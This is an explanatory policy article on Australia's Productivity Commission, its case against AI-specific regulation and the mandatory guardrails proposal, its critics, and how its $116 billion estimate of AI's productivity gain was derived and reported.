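# Australia's Productivity Commission and its case against AI-specific regulation

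## The Productivity Commission and its advice on AI from 2023 to 2025

The Productivity Commission is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. It has no power to make or enforce rules. Since 2024 it has argued that Australia should deal with harms from artificial intelligence (AI) through existing laws, amended where they fall short, and that AI-specific law should be a last resort. In August 2025 it urged the government to pause a plan for "mandatory guardrails", ten legal duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. The government moved away from that plan in December 2025 and announced mandatory national standards for AI in July 2026.

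The Commission works under the Productivity Commission Act 1998, which underpins its independence and requires commissioners to disclose any interest that could conflict with their work. For an inquiry of this kind, the Treasurer sends the Commission terms of reference. The Commission then invites submissions, publishes a draft, takes another round of comments and delivers a final report, which the government is free to ignore. As of 2025, for example, Australia had not adopted the broad American-style "fair use" exception to copyright that both the Commission and the Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended.

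Two commissioners, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, ran the 2025 inquiry that produced the advice on guardrails. King, who teaches economics part-time at Monash University, had also worked on the Commission's earlier AI papers. The economist Danielle Wood chaired the Commission throughout 2024 and 2025.

The Productivity Commission judges regulation by comparing its costs with its benefits. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the inquiry's final report, assesses a new law by whether it leaves the country better off than a realistic alternative without it. King and Abramson accepted that adequate consumer protection will always reduce innovation to some extent, and asked governments to keep that loss as small as possible. For AI, only the additional harm counts under this test, so fraud committed with AI matters to the extent that it exceeds the fraud that would have happened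 anyway. Anyone who proposes a new rule must therefore first show a gap in existing law, and much of the later dispute over guardrails stems from this requirement.

### From digital skills to AI law

The Commission's advice on AI grew out of a much wider review of productivity, the five-year inquiry *Advancing Prosperity* (2023), whose fourth volume covered data and digital technology. The Commission drew on that inquiry for a parliamentary committee in *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), where it identified digital skills and faster, more reliable internet access as two foundations for AI adoption. It said governments could raise digital skills through flexible on-the-job training and better-targeted skilled migration.

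The Productivity Commission first treated AI as a subject in its own right in *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, a set of three research papers dated January 2024 and released on 1 February. The main finding of the first paper, on uptake, was that businesses would adopt much of the technology without direct government help, often by default, as suppliers added AI to software that firms already used. The larger gains would come more slowly, because firms would have to retrain staff and rebuild their processes. The Commission also advised against sponsoring particular parts of the industry. A few global companies already dominated the supply of chips, cloud computing and foundation models (the very large models on which others build applications), and Australian policy was unlikely to change that. Australia had better prospects in adapting such models to local uses or training smaller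 ones on high-quality data. Governments could help most by setting a good example in the AI they bought and used, and by sharing data safely.

The second paper covered regulation and introduced the position that the Commission defended for the next two years. Australia already had "technology-neutral" laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and negligence, meaning that they applied whatever tool caused the harm. Australia was also likely to import most of its AI, so suppliers might bypass the country if its rules departed from emerging global norms. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, King said that "before jumping to new AI-specific laws, we should examine existing regulations". He expected AI to expose gaps in those laws but objected to legislating before anyone had found them.

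The third paper was about data, which the Commission considered underused in Australia. It recommended enforcing existing protections more strongly so that people would have more confidence in data sharing. It also recommended clear rules on text and data mining, which is the copying of works for computer analysis, including the training of AI models.

In May 2024 the Commission put the argument to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which the Senate had set up that March. Its submission argued that AI could raise productivity substantially, that regulation should enable adoption, and that better access to data would improve the models. The Commission said a government should first check whether existing rules can manage the risk and whether regulators have the skills and money to apply them. If the rules fall short, it should clarify or amend them through legislation,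 guidance or test cases. New regulation should come only after that, and it should be technology-neutral and proportionate to the risk.

The Commission used medicine as its worked example. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, typically exempts software that makes recommendations to a clinician without replacing the clinician's judgement. Generative AI makes that exemption harder to justify, since a busy doctor may defer to a fluent recommendation whose basis nobody can inspect. The Commission proposed that the government revisit the exemption, then issue guidance or clarify its scope, and amend the regulator's existing framework if that was not enough. It preferred all of these steps to a new rule about AI. The example suits the Commission's case because medical devices already have a specialist regulator that approves products before sale,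 which many other uses of AI lack.

### The mandatory guardrails and the Senate's call for an AI Act

The government was by then moving the other way. In January 2024, the same month that appears on the Commission's three papers, it had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), described current regulation as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It proposed ten duties for developers, who build, train or adapt AI models, and deployers, who use AI systems to provide a product or service. Where the AI was high-risk, these organisations would have to:

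1. set up and publish an accountability process, with named roles and a plan for compliance
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that a human can understand the system and step in
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI has generated content
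7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
10. carry out conformity assessments to certify that they comply.

A month earlier, the department had published an almost identical list as a voluntary standard for organisations. The only difference was the tenth item, where the mandatory version had certification instead of consultation with the people affected.

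An AI system could count as high-risk in either of two ways. The first depended on its intended or foreseeable use. Organisations would weigh the risk to human rights, physical or mental health and safety, a person's legal position, groups and the collective rights of cultural groups, and the economy, society, environment and rule of law. They would then consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. A program that screens job applicants' CVs would qualify, but one that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

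The second way concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The department was less clear about how many models this would cover. It first limited the category to advanced, highly capable models and asked whether a threshold of computing power should define them, but later in the same document it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The Commission's criticisms assumed the narrower category, with a threshold still to be set.

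The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited the Commission's 2023 volume on data and digital technology in support of a "risk-based" approach, but the two bodies meant different things by the phrase. The department used it to justify acting before harm occurs, and pointed to the precautionary principle that governments apply to food safety, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. The Commission meant measuring the extra risk in each use of AI and checking what current law already does about it.

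The department offered three options for making the duties binding: write the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law and amend other statutes to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The first option would have applied the same ten duties in every sector, whether or not a review had found a gap there, so it was less close to the Commission's advice than it sounds. Consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024) counted 275 published submissions by mid-October.

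The Senate committee delivered its final report on 26 November 2024 (Burrett, Gordon and colleagues, *Increased AI regulation?*, 2024). In the first of its thirteen recommendations, the committee explicitly chose the department's third and most far-reaching option, "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI" (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). It wanted the law to define high risk by principles and to add a non-exhaustive list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models, such as large language models. It also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, and asked that developers disclose, license and pay for the copyrighted works in their training data.

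Two senators from the conservative Coalition, then in opposition, dissented from the committee. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but held that safeguards should not come at the expense of the opportunities AI offers. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response to the committee until 1 April 2026, about sixteen months later.

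### The 2025 inquiry

On 13 December 2024, seventeen days after the committee reported, the Commission received a request from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for five parallel inquiries into how to raise Australia's productivity growth, which in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years. The inquiries covered the dynamism of the economy, the skills of the workforce, data and digital technology, the delivery of care, and the shift to cheaper and cleaner energy. Chalmers wanted interim reports in the middle of 2025 and final reports within twelve months.

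The terms of reference did not mention AI or the guardrails. King and Abramson chose to focus their AI chapter on regulation. Their reasons included the lack of international agreement, industry requests for certainty, and the proposals then before the Australian Government. The Commission called for ideas in January 2025 and released its interim report on 5 August, with comments due by 15 September. It then received more than 700 submissions. The final report is dated 10 December 2025, three days before the Treasurer's deadline, and the Commission released it on 19 December.

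AI regulation was only one part of the inquiry, and the Commission revised most of the rest between the interim and final reports. The interim report proposed new, cheaper ways for people to obtain data about themselves, so that a tenant could show a rental record to a new landlord or a farmer could combine data from different machines. The final report instead recommended fixing the Consumer Data Right, the existing scheme for sharing banking and energy data, and making it flexible enough for other sectors. Both reports estimated that a mature data-sharing regime could add up to $10 billion to GDP. The interim report also proposed letting businesses comply with the Privacy Act by meeting set outcomes instead of following prescribed controls. The final report went further and recommended a general duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, which would ultimately replace the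 current privacy principles. It left out an interim recommendation against a "right to erasure". The proposal to make digital financial reports the default for listed companies and other disclosing entities changed least, mainly gaining detail about file formats and the corporate regulator's role. The interim report had only asked for views on copyright, but the final report gave it a chapter and recommended waiting.

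### The recommendations on AI

The interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) contained three draft recommendations on AI. The first was to complete, publish and act on "gap analyses", reviews of whether existing law covers the extra risk that AI brings to a particular use and, if not, how to amend it. Reviews under way should finish as soon as possible, and the rest should begin immediately. The second was to use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, where existing frameworks could not be sufficiently adapted and technology-neutral regulation was not feasible.

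The third recommendation applied this to the government's own plan. The Commission wrote that "steps to mandate the guardrails should be paused" until the reviews were complete. Even then, the guardrails should apply only to harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law could deal with. In the body of the report, the Commission went a little further and asked the government to pause consideration of any new economy-wide regulation specific to AI. Neither passage set a date. The reviews would span health, consumer protection, criminal law, defence, finance, media and intellectual property, and the Commission wanted the government to act on the results as well as publish them, so the pause could have lasted for years.

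In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government decided to rely on existing law. The Commission's final report therefore dropped its third recommendation, which had asked the government to pause work on its proposed guardrails until some reviews were finished. The second recommendation still treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort, and a new sentence extended that rule to whole-of-economy regulation, naming both the European Union's AI Act and the government's "previous proposal" for guardrails. The Commission had first asked the government to wait for the reviews, and now gave standing advice against this type of law.

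The Commission also loosened the test slightly. Under the interim wording, the government could consider an AI-specific law only if a technology-neutral one was infeasible. Under the final wording, it could also do so if a technology-neutral law was feasible but "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". This is a real concession to people who doubted that general laws would be enough, although the government would still have to show that those laws fail for each use of AI it wanted to regulate.

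The Productivity Commission's call for gap analyses barely changed. The Commission welcomed the National AI Plan but wanted the government to commit explicitly to using technology-specific regulation only as a last resort. Under its advice, the government could still consider AI-specific law, including the guardrails, for any harms that remained once the reviews and resulting reforms were complete.

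## The dispute over whether existing law is enough

The Productivity Commission based its case on the claim that few of the harms people fear from AI are wholly new. Fraud, discrimination and privacy breaches were unlawful before generative AI. AI lets people commit them more cheaply and on a larger scale, so the Commission's test counts only the harm that AI adds.

King and Abramson preferred technology-neutral law for practical reasons. An employer who discriminates against job applicants does the same damage with or without software, so a rule covering only software would leave a loophole for discrimination by other means. Such a rule could also discourage employers from using a new tool that was no worse than the old one, and it would soon be out of date.

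### How the test works

The Commission had outlined its test to the Senate committee. It added detail in a response to the guardrails proposal, the Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), and in the 2025 inquiry. An agency applying the test takes up to six steps:

1. Identify how people use AI now, or soon will, and who can control the risk: the developer, the deployer or the user.
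2. Estimate the added risk by comparing the use of AI with what would happen without it. The benchmark for a self-driving car is a competent licensed driver, and not a world without road deaths.
3. Check whether existing law, properly enforced, already covers that added risk. Competition and concern for reputation may also reduce it.
4. If the law falls short, clarify or amend it.
5. If amendment is not enough, consider a new technology-neutral law, provided that its benefits exceed its costs.
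6. Consider AI-specific law only if a neutral law is infeasible or cannot adequately reduce the risk.

The remedy depends on the kind of gap. Where AI makes a previously rare harm common, the Productivity Commission favours a new technology-neutral law. Its example is the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, which made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Where an existing law may not cover AI, parliament can change the definitions, as the Treasury's review of consumer law suggested for "manufacturer". Where AI makes a familiar offence such as fraud more frequent, the Commission would first try better enforcement or heavier penalties. It left a fourth problem, who is liable when an AI system causes harm, largely to future reviews.

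The second step is the hardest because few people have measured the added harm. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney complained that the Commission had estimated the economic gains from AI without any comparable figure for the damage. They offered a rough figure for scams, which cost Australians more than $2 billion in 2024. Losses rose by over 25% in early 2025, and they attributed the rise to AI, which gave an added cost of about $500 million a year. That is probably too high, since some of the increase may have had other causes, but it is the type of estimate that the test requires.

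### Medical devices and motor vehicles

King and Abramson recommended one completed review as a template for the rest. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) opened that review in September 2024 with a consultation paper, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which asked whether definitions in the legislation should change. It published the results in July 2025 as *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*.

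The regulator found its legislation largely appropriate for AI, but said some terms, including "manufacturer" and "sponsor", might need amending because it was unclear how they applied to AI. Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues (2025) report in *TGA publishes consultation findings* that the agency received 53 responses and recommended an urgent review of how it regulates digital mental health tools. It also looked at digital scribes, which are programs that take notes during medical consultations. The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* quotes the regulator's finding that scribes frequently offered diagnoses and treatment options. Scribes that did so met the definition of a medical device and needed approval before sale.

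For scribes, the test worked much as the Commission hoped. The law already covered the product and only needed to be explained and enforced. The TGA has since published guidance on when its rules apply to software and made such software one of its 12 compliance priorities for 2026 and 2027, as the law firm Clayton Utz reported in *Healthcare software*. But the review took about ten months from consultation to publication, concentrated on one area of law, and in many of its findings only called for further review. The Commission wanted similar work across most of civil and criminal law.

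The Commission also gave motor vehicles as an example of a product for which general law is not enough. Every model must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it, because the government judged that technology-neutral rules could not sufficiently reduce the danger from design defects. Safety researchers see a similar danger in advanced AI, where the product itself may be faulty and the buyer cannot inspect it. King and Abramson did not explain why AI models should be treated differently from cars.

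### Three objections to the guardrails

The Productivity Commission considered the ten guardrails well suited to voluntary use, especially by small businesses without formal procedures for managing risk. It had three objections to making them law.

The Productivity Commission objected first that the guardrails would apply to every high-risk use, even where existing law or a new technology-neutral law could address the risk. This objection is most persuasive against a single AI Act, which the Commission had already ruled out in October 2024. It was more open then to the department's second option, a framework law with amendments to other statutes, and said the government could consider such a law if it was more consistent and easier to amend than sector-by-sector changes.

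The Commission also complained that the proposal would class all general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include everyday tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Businesses could reasonably object to a duty whose scope they did not know. The government could have fixed that by setting a threshold, but the department's concern about unforeseen uses would have remained. The Commission responded in 2024 that the government should wait to see how the technology developed, since rules based on speculative harms were likely to be ineffective or too restrictive.

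The Commission's last objection was that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm. It also argued that they would repeat existing requirements in areas such as medical devices. The argument about repetition is stronger, because the medical device rules that the Commission admires also rely on checks before sale. Rules about outcomes work best when a court can trace the harm and order compensation. The Commission had written in 2024 that negligence and consumer law may be adequate where harms are "reversible and compensable", which leaves open what to do about harms that are neither.

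### Does regulation deter innovation?

For evidence that regulation can deter innovation, the Productivity Commission turned to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. It cited studies that found the following:

- European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms.
- Investment in technology ventures fell by 24%, also relative to the United States.
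- The number of new apps entering the global market halved.
- Profits at data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.

The Commission acknowledged that most of the studies cover only the short term and that firms may since have adapted. It also noted that changes in market concentration may explain part of the effect, and that comparisons with American firms may understate the GDPR's effect because many of those firms also had to comply with it.

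The fall in stored data is weak evidence of harm, because one aim of the GDPR was to make firms keep less personal data. The figures for investment and apps are more worrying. In reply, Davis and colleagues fairly criticised the Commission for counting the costs of privacy law but ignoring the breaches it prevents. They went too far in claiming that there is little, if any, evidence that such laws stifle innovation, because the studies are such evidence. They also pointed to California, which has both strict privacy law and a thriving technology industry, but that industry developed long before the law.

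The effects of a privacy law may also be a limited guide to those of an AI law. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, while the guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The studies make it plausible that a badly designed AI law would keep some small firms out of the market, but they cannot show how many.

The Commission's other evidence came from Australian companies. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect, in which unfinished legislation dampened investment. Montu, a healthcare company, reported hesitancy about adopting AI and feared regulatory overreach, but added that a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know whether and when the guardrails would go ahead, and who would be liable. Deciding either way on legislation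 would have answered MYOB's questions, but a pause without an end date answered none of them. The Commission conceded that it did not know how far policy explained the low rate of AI adoption by Australian businesses.

### What other countries have done

The Productivity Commission wanted Australia to be a "regulation taker" that follows international standards, but it found no consensus to follow. In its survey of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the group's GDP. Those with no AI-specific law produced 49%, and those with narrow laws produced the rest.

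Weighting by GDP gives the United States great influence over this result, and the Commission divided American output among the states according to each state's laws. A count of countries instead shows that 23 of the 38 had passed broad AI law and 14 had passed none. But 22 of the 23 belong to the European Union and share one statute, so the count exaggerates how many governments chose that approach independently. Neither measure shows which approach works better. A country without an AI law has not necessarily adopted the Commission's method. The law firm HWL Ebsworth observed in *Productivity Commission releases interim report on harnessing data and digital technology* that no jurisdiction had yet implemented the sector-by-sector model that the Commission proposed.

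The European Union has since postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). But New York and Illinois have adopted laws for developers of the most capable models that resemble California's and take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

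Davis and colleagues doubted that Australians would benefit from other countries' rules. Meta, for example, let its European users opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI models but did not offer Australians the same choice, because no Australian law required it. Foreign rules also don't apply to Australian companies that sell only in Australia.

### Support from business

Business groups mostly sided with the Productivity Commission. It listed the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers among those that favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA) supported AI-specific law as a last resort. The transport technology body ITS Australia (2025) welcomed outcomes-based regulation but warned that pausing the guardrails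 "carries risks" for an industry already using AI.

Many of these organisations would have had to comply with the guardrails, so their support is not surprising. The Commission also heard in submissions that larger organisations already followed similar practices. If so, the guardrails would have raised costs less for them than for smaller or less careful organisations.

### The critics and the Commission's replies

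Few participants objected to the gap analyses themselves. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, supported them, agreed that AI-specific law should be a last resort and preferred targeted legislation to a comprehensive AI Act. It still opposed the pause because the technology was changing quickly and the whole economy was taking it up. The Commission replied that guardrails designed before the reviews could not have clarified how they fitted with other law. This is a good reason to let the reviews shape the final rules, but a weaker reason to stop work on them in the meantime.

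Davis and colleagues proposed a "third way" between the US federal government's permissive approach and the European Union's detailed rules. They agreed with the Commission that technology-neutral law should be the default. But they called a review of all Australian law "a Herculean task", and wanted a quick analysis of the most serious risks while work on the guardrails continued. Parliament would then pass a framework law with standard definitions, a method for assessing risk and a duty to take reasonable steps to reduce it. Other statutes could depart from these defaults. The framework law would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects, unless they could show otherwise.

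Davis and colleagues argued that proportionate rules of this kind would help businesses adopt AI, because firms invest more readily when they know the rules, and customers accept products they trust. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI. Davis and colleagues also cited their institute's then-unpublished research with the e61 Institute, in which a pragmatic, technology-neutral approach was judged best for productivity. They describe this approach as relying on current law first and departing from it only where there is a case for doing so. That is close to the Commission's position, so the research is weaker support for the need for a framework law.

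The Productivity Commission agreed that reliable regulation builds trust, but expected new laws to increase uncertainty until courts had interpreted them. It rejected running both processes together because the guardrails proposed in 2024 would still have been designed without the reviews. This objection is stronger against the original guardrails than against the proposal from Davis and colleagues, who wanted a quick review to guide reform and then a more flexible law. The Commission did not discuss their framework law in its chapter on AI, although it had been willing to consider one a year earlier.

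Another group of scholars doubted that existing law was enough on its own. The ADM+S Centre, a university research centre on automated decision-making, told the inquiry that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is extremely difficult. For instance, someone refused a loan by an algorithm may have a right not to be discriminated against but no way to prove that discrimination occurred. Overarching legislation would help people use such rights. Sheard, Suzor and colleagues added in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, a summary of the centre's submission, that the interim report disregarded evidence of harm and gaps that regulators and law reform bodies had already found.

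The Commission answered that this was not true of all laws. It argued that liability is already clear in some high-risk uses and that the guardrails would not settle it in others, so each area needs its own remedy. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that every existing law needs an AI Act to support it. It is weaker where the same lack of records and information obstructs claims under several laws, because a common duty to keep and share records might then be simpler than amending each law.

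The most fundamental criticism came from Gradient Institute, a non-profit organisation that researches AI safety. Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) includes a simple exercise: replace "AI" in the Commission's recommendations with some new form of transport whose capabilities are fixed and well understood, and the advice stays the same. Gradient considered the advice sound for ordinary technology, and for older AI such as credit scoring, but not for the most advanced general-purpose models. It gave three reasons, drawing on the International AI Safety Report of 2025:

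- The capabilities of these models may change at any speed from slow to extremely rapid, so a review may be out of date when it appears.
- People use the models for tasks that nobody anticipated, so a review of known uses will miss some of the risks.
- Even developers understand little about how their models work internally, so regulators cannot be expected to assess them reliably.

Gradient's priority was a national body to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and advise the government on when to act. It did not conclude that Australia should pass broad mandatory rules at once. The government announced an AI Safety Institute before the Productivity Commission finished its inquiry, and the Commission expected it to monitor and test AI and help regulators with their reviews. The Commission also favoured repeating reviews regularly in fast-moving fields. These measures partly address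 Gradient's concerns about speed and expertise. But the final report kept the review of individual uses as its basic method and did not distinguish advanced models from other AI, so it did not answer the argument about risks in the model itself.

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation concerned with AI safety, had warned the inquiry that AI could help people commit acts such as terrorism and that its development might outpace regulators. It was among the participants who opposed waiting for the reviews, as was the human rights charity Digital Rights Watch in *Submission to the Productivity Commission regarding Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025). For crimes that AI makes more likely, the Commission recommends stronger enforcement or penalties, followed by technology-specific law if those fail. A government can try this approach with fraud, measure the losses and then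 legislate, but it could not safely do so with a biological attack. The Commission listed biological attacks and loss of control over AI as potential harms, but did not identify which existing laws would reduce either risk.

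## How large the gains from AI would be and who would receive them

The Productivity Commission's caution about new rules depends partly on how much Australia could lose if those rules slowed AI down. In both its interim and final reports, the Commission judged that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over ten years. It calculated that this would raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by about 4.3% and add about $116 billion to GDP. The estimates it reviewed for multifactor productivity gains ranged from 0.5% to 13%, and even a 0.5% gain would be worth about $26 billion.

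### How the Commission reached 2.3%

The Productivity Commission explained the calculation in an appendix to its final report. It started from the lowest published estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and changed two of his assumptions. Both calculations use Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy equals the share of economic activity that AI affects multiplied by the productivity gain in that activity.

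Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the United States and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those, so AI would affect 4.6% of activity. He took an average labour saving of 21.5% from experiments with workers, after allowing for smaller savings on difficult tasks. Labour receives only a little over half of the income in the affected industries, so he converted this saving to a productivity gain of 11.5%. Multiplying 4.6% by 11.5% gives a productivity gain of 0.53% for the whole economy.

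The Commission thought businesses would use AI for many more tasks than the 23% Acemoglu assumed. His figure came from a study of computer vision in which each firm built its own system at 2022 computing prices. Computing has become much cheaper since then, and most firms can subscribe to a tool such as ChatGPT instead. The Commission assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would involve ready-made ones, profitable for 90%, which gives an average of 70%.

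The Commission also disagreed that AI saves only labour. A programmer who works faster gets more out of a laptop and an office. The Commission assumed that half of all uses would save capital in this way, which raised the gain on affected tasks to 16.4%.

| Assumption or result | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
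| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saving on affected tasks | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Multifactor productivity gain on affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The change to adoption matters most. On its own it would raise Acemoglu's result to about 1.6%, while the change to capital would raise it only to about 0.75%. The Commission had good reason to expect wider adoption, because a premium chatbot subscription costs about $40 a month and a 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth $150 a month. But firms must also pay to retrain staff and reorganise work. The Commission assumed the two half-and-half splits without measurements to support them.

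Most of the other studies produced higher figures, including 2.9% for the European Union, 5.7% for Canada and 6.8% for the United States. The Commission took this as support for its view that 2.3% was conservative. But these three studies use the same task-based method, so they are not fully independent evidence. The 13% figure comes from a comparison with earlier technological revolutions. None of the studies in the Commission's table was about Australia.

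### What the $116 billion means

Labour productivity rises by more than multifactor productivity because firms respond to higher returns by investing, which gives each worker more equipment. In the Commission's figures, labour receives 53% of income and capital 47%. If hours worked stay the same, growth in output equals growth in multifactor productivity plus 0.47 times growth in capital. If capital also grows as fast as output, this simplifies to:

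growth in output = growth in multifactor productivity ÷ 0.53

Dividing 2.3% by 0.53 gives about 4.3%. Since hours do not change, output per hour and GDP rise by the same percentage.

Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is about $115 billion, or $116 billion with the unrounded percentage. This is therefore the amount by which yearly GDP would be higher after ten years. The appendix confirms this by equating the $116 billion with $4,400 per person, which matches one year's extra output divided among about 26 million people. It also converts a 0.5% productivity gain from better use of data into $13 billion in the same way, and describes that amount as annual.

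Some press reports made the figure sound like a ten-year total. InnovationAus' *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn* said that AI would add the $116 billion "over the next decade", and Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* described it as extra activity "over this period". The Commission encouraged the mistake by using similar wording. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be about $640 billion.

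In August 2026 the consultancy EY estimated that AI could add $116 billion to GDP, the same figure as the Commission's, and 44,000 jobs, according to Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to Australian economy* (2026). EY reported its figure alongside a productivity gain of "up to" 2.4%, whereas the Commission presented its own estimate as cautious, so the two reports agree less than the matching totals suggest.

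### What the estimate says about regulation

The Productivity Commission's $116 billion figure is an estimate of AI's total effect. The calculation does not compare Australia with and without guardrails, so it does not show that pausing AI rules would unlock that sum, as the InnovationAus headline implied. The Commission acknowledged that it had been unable to estimate the effects of AI reforms directly, and offered the total as a benchmark.

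None of the assumptions in the calculation depends on regulation, but a law could change the gain by changing adoption. If a law reduced profitable adoption by a tenth, from 70% of suitable tasks to 63%, the yearly gain would fall by about $12 billion. The gain could rise if a law made customers and firms more willing to trust AI. The Commission's closest evidence on such effects was the research on European privacy law. The $116 billion estimate is a reason to avoid rules that would greatly reduce adoption, but it does not show whether the guardrails would have done so.

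### Is the estimate too high or too low?

Critics have called the estimate both too high and too low. The think tank Per Capita doubted that the gains were assured. The Commission's own appendix lists weak competition, slow uptake and the movement of workers into less productive industries among the things that could reduce them.

Bill Browne made the opposite criticism in September 2026 in The Point, a publication of the Australia Institute, another think tank. AI developers say they aim to match or exceed human experts, and Browne noted that AI could already solve mathematical problems and make better predictions than expert forecasters. He argued that a technology that replaced accountants, academics and public servants would transform the economy, yet the Commission's estimated gain would be less than half of the growth that Australia expects anyway. He concluded that if the modelling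 is right, AI will have failed by its creators' standard.

Browne treated $116 billion as the top of the Commission's range, although the Commission considered larger gains likely. His main point still holds, because the Commission's estimate covers only tasks that people already do, and the Commission accepted that most of its evidence on labour savings came from earlier models. It mentioned that AI might speed up science and create new products, but did not estimate the value of either. AI powerful enough to produce much larger gains would probably also cause more disruption, so gradual amendment of existing laws suits the modest AI assumed in the Commission's estimate better than the AI Browne describes.

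Treasury has also combined strong language about AI with modest numbers. In a paper for the Treasurer, reported at the start of September 2026, it called AI the first credible accelerator of global productivity growth in nearly two decades. According to Information Age, Treasury put the possible boost to Australian productivity at 1.5% to 2% a year but kept the growth forecast at 1.2% because of how Australian businesses currently use AI. About two-thirds use it in some form, but fewer than one in ten describe their use as significant. Switzer, an investment news site, reported a downside scenario in which productivity growth stays near its current underlying rate of 0.5% to 0.8%. Since the forecast and the downside are both rates of total growth, the 1.5% to 2% is probably also a total rate rather than the amount AI would add.

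Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), which projects the economy and the budget over the next 40 years, opens with a chapter on "the artificial intelligence (AI) revolution" but assumes that productivity will grow by an average of 1.2% a year. Browne pointed out that the figure was the same ten years ago, before ChatGPT. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* misread the figure by attributing all of it to AI. Officials told a Senate hearing that 1.2% is Treasury's existing long-term assumption for all productivity growth, Shepparton News reported.

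The Commission's estimated gain of 4.3% over ten years is about 0.4 percentage points a year. Adding that to an underlying rate of 0.5% to 0.8% would bring growth to between 0.9% and 1.2%. On these figures, AI would do little more than lift Australia to the growth rate that Treasury already assumes.

### Jobs and wages

The $116 billion estimate is based on the assumption that employment and working hours stay at current levels. It counts the labour that AI saves as a gain, provided that the people whose work is replaced find other jobs. If many did not, the gain would be smaller and less evenly shared. Rintoul's *AI is a 'Game-Changer'* reports that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, welcomed the Commission's figure in August 2025 and promised to find a "middle path" between productivity and job losses.

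The Commission considered the effect on jobs highly uncertain. It said most forecasts show a net increase, and cited the World Economic Forum's projection that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 9 million. AI can raise employment in an industry if it lowers prices enough for customers to buy much more. But the new jobs may not go to the people who lose theirs, and the studies project that clerical and administrative workers will be hit hardest. The Commission said the government might need to pay for retraining if AI displaced many workers, but made no recommendation about it.

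Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on workforce needs, published a study of generative AI in August 2025, shortly after the Productivity Commission's interim report. It found that in most occupations AI was more likely to help with a task than to automate it. Its modelling still predicted job losses at first, followed by more job creation than without AI. The Commission reported both findings. A government that accepted them would need to support displaced workers even if it expected employment to recover.

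Higher productivity can raise wages, but how much depends on how employers and workers divide the gain. Time that AI saves can become shorter hours, extra output, better quality or lower labour costs. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), the media union MEAA called the assumption that productivity automatically "trickles down" to real wages "increasingly tenuous".

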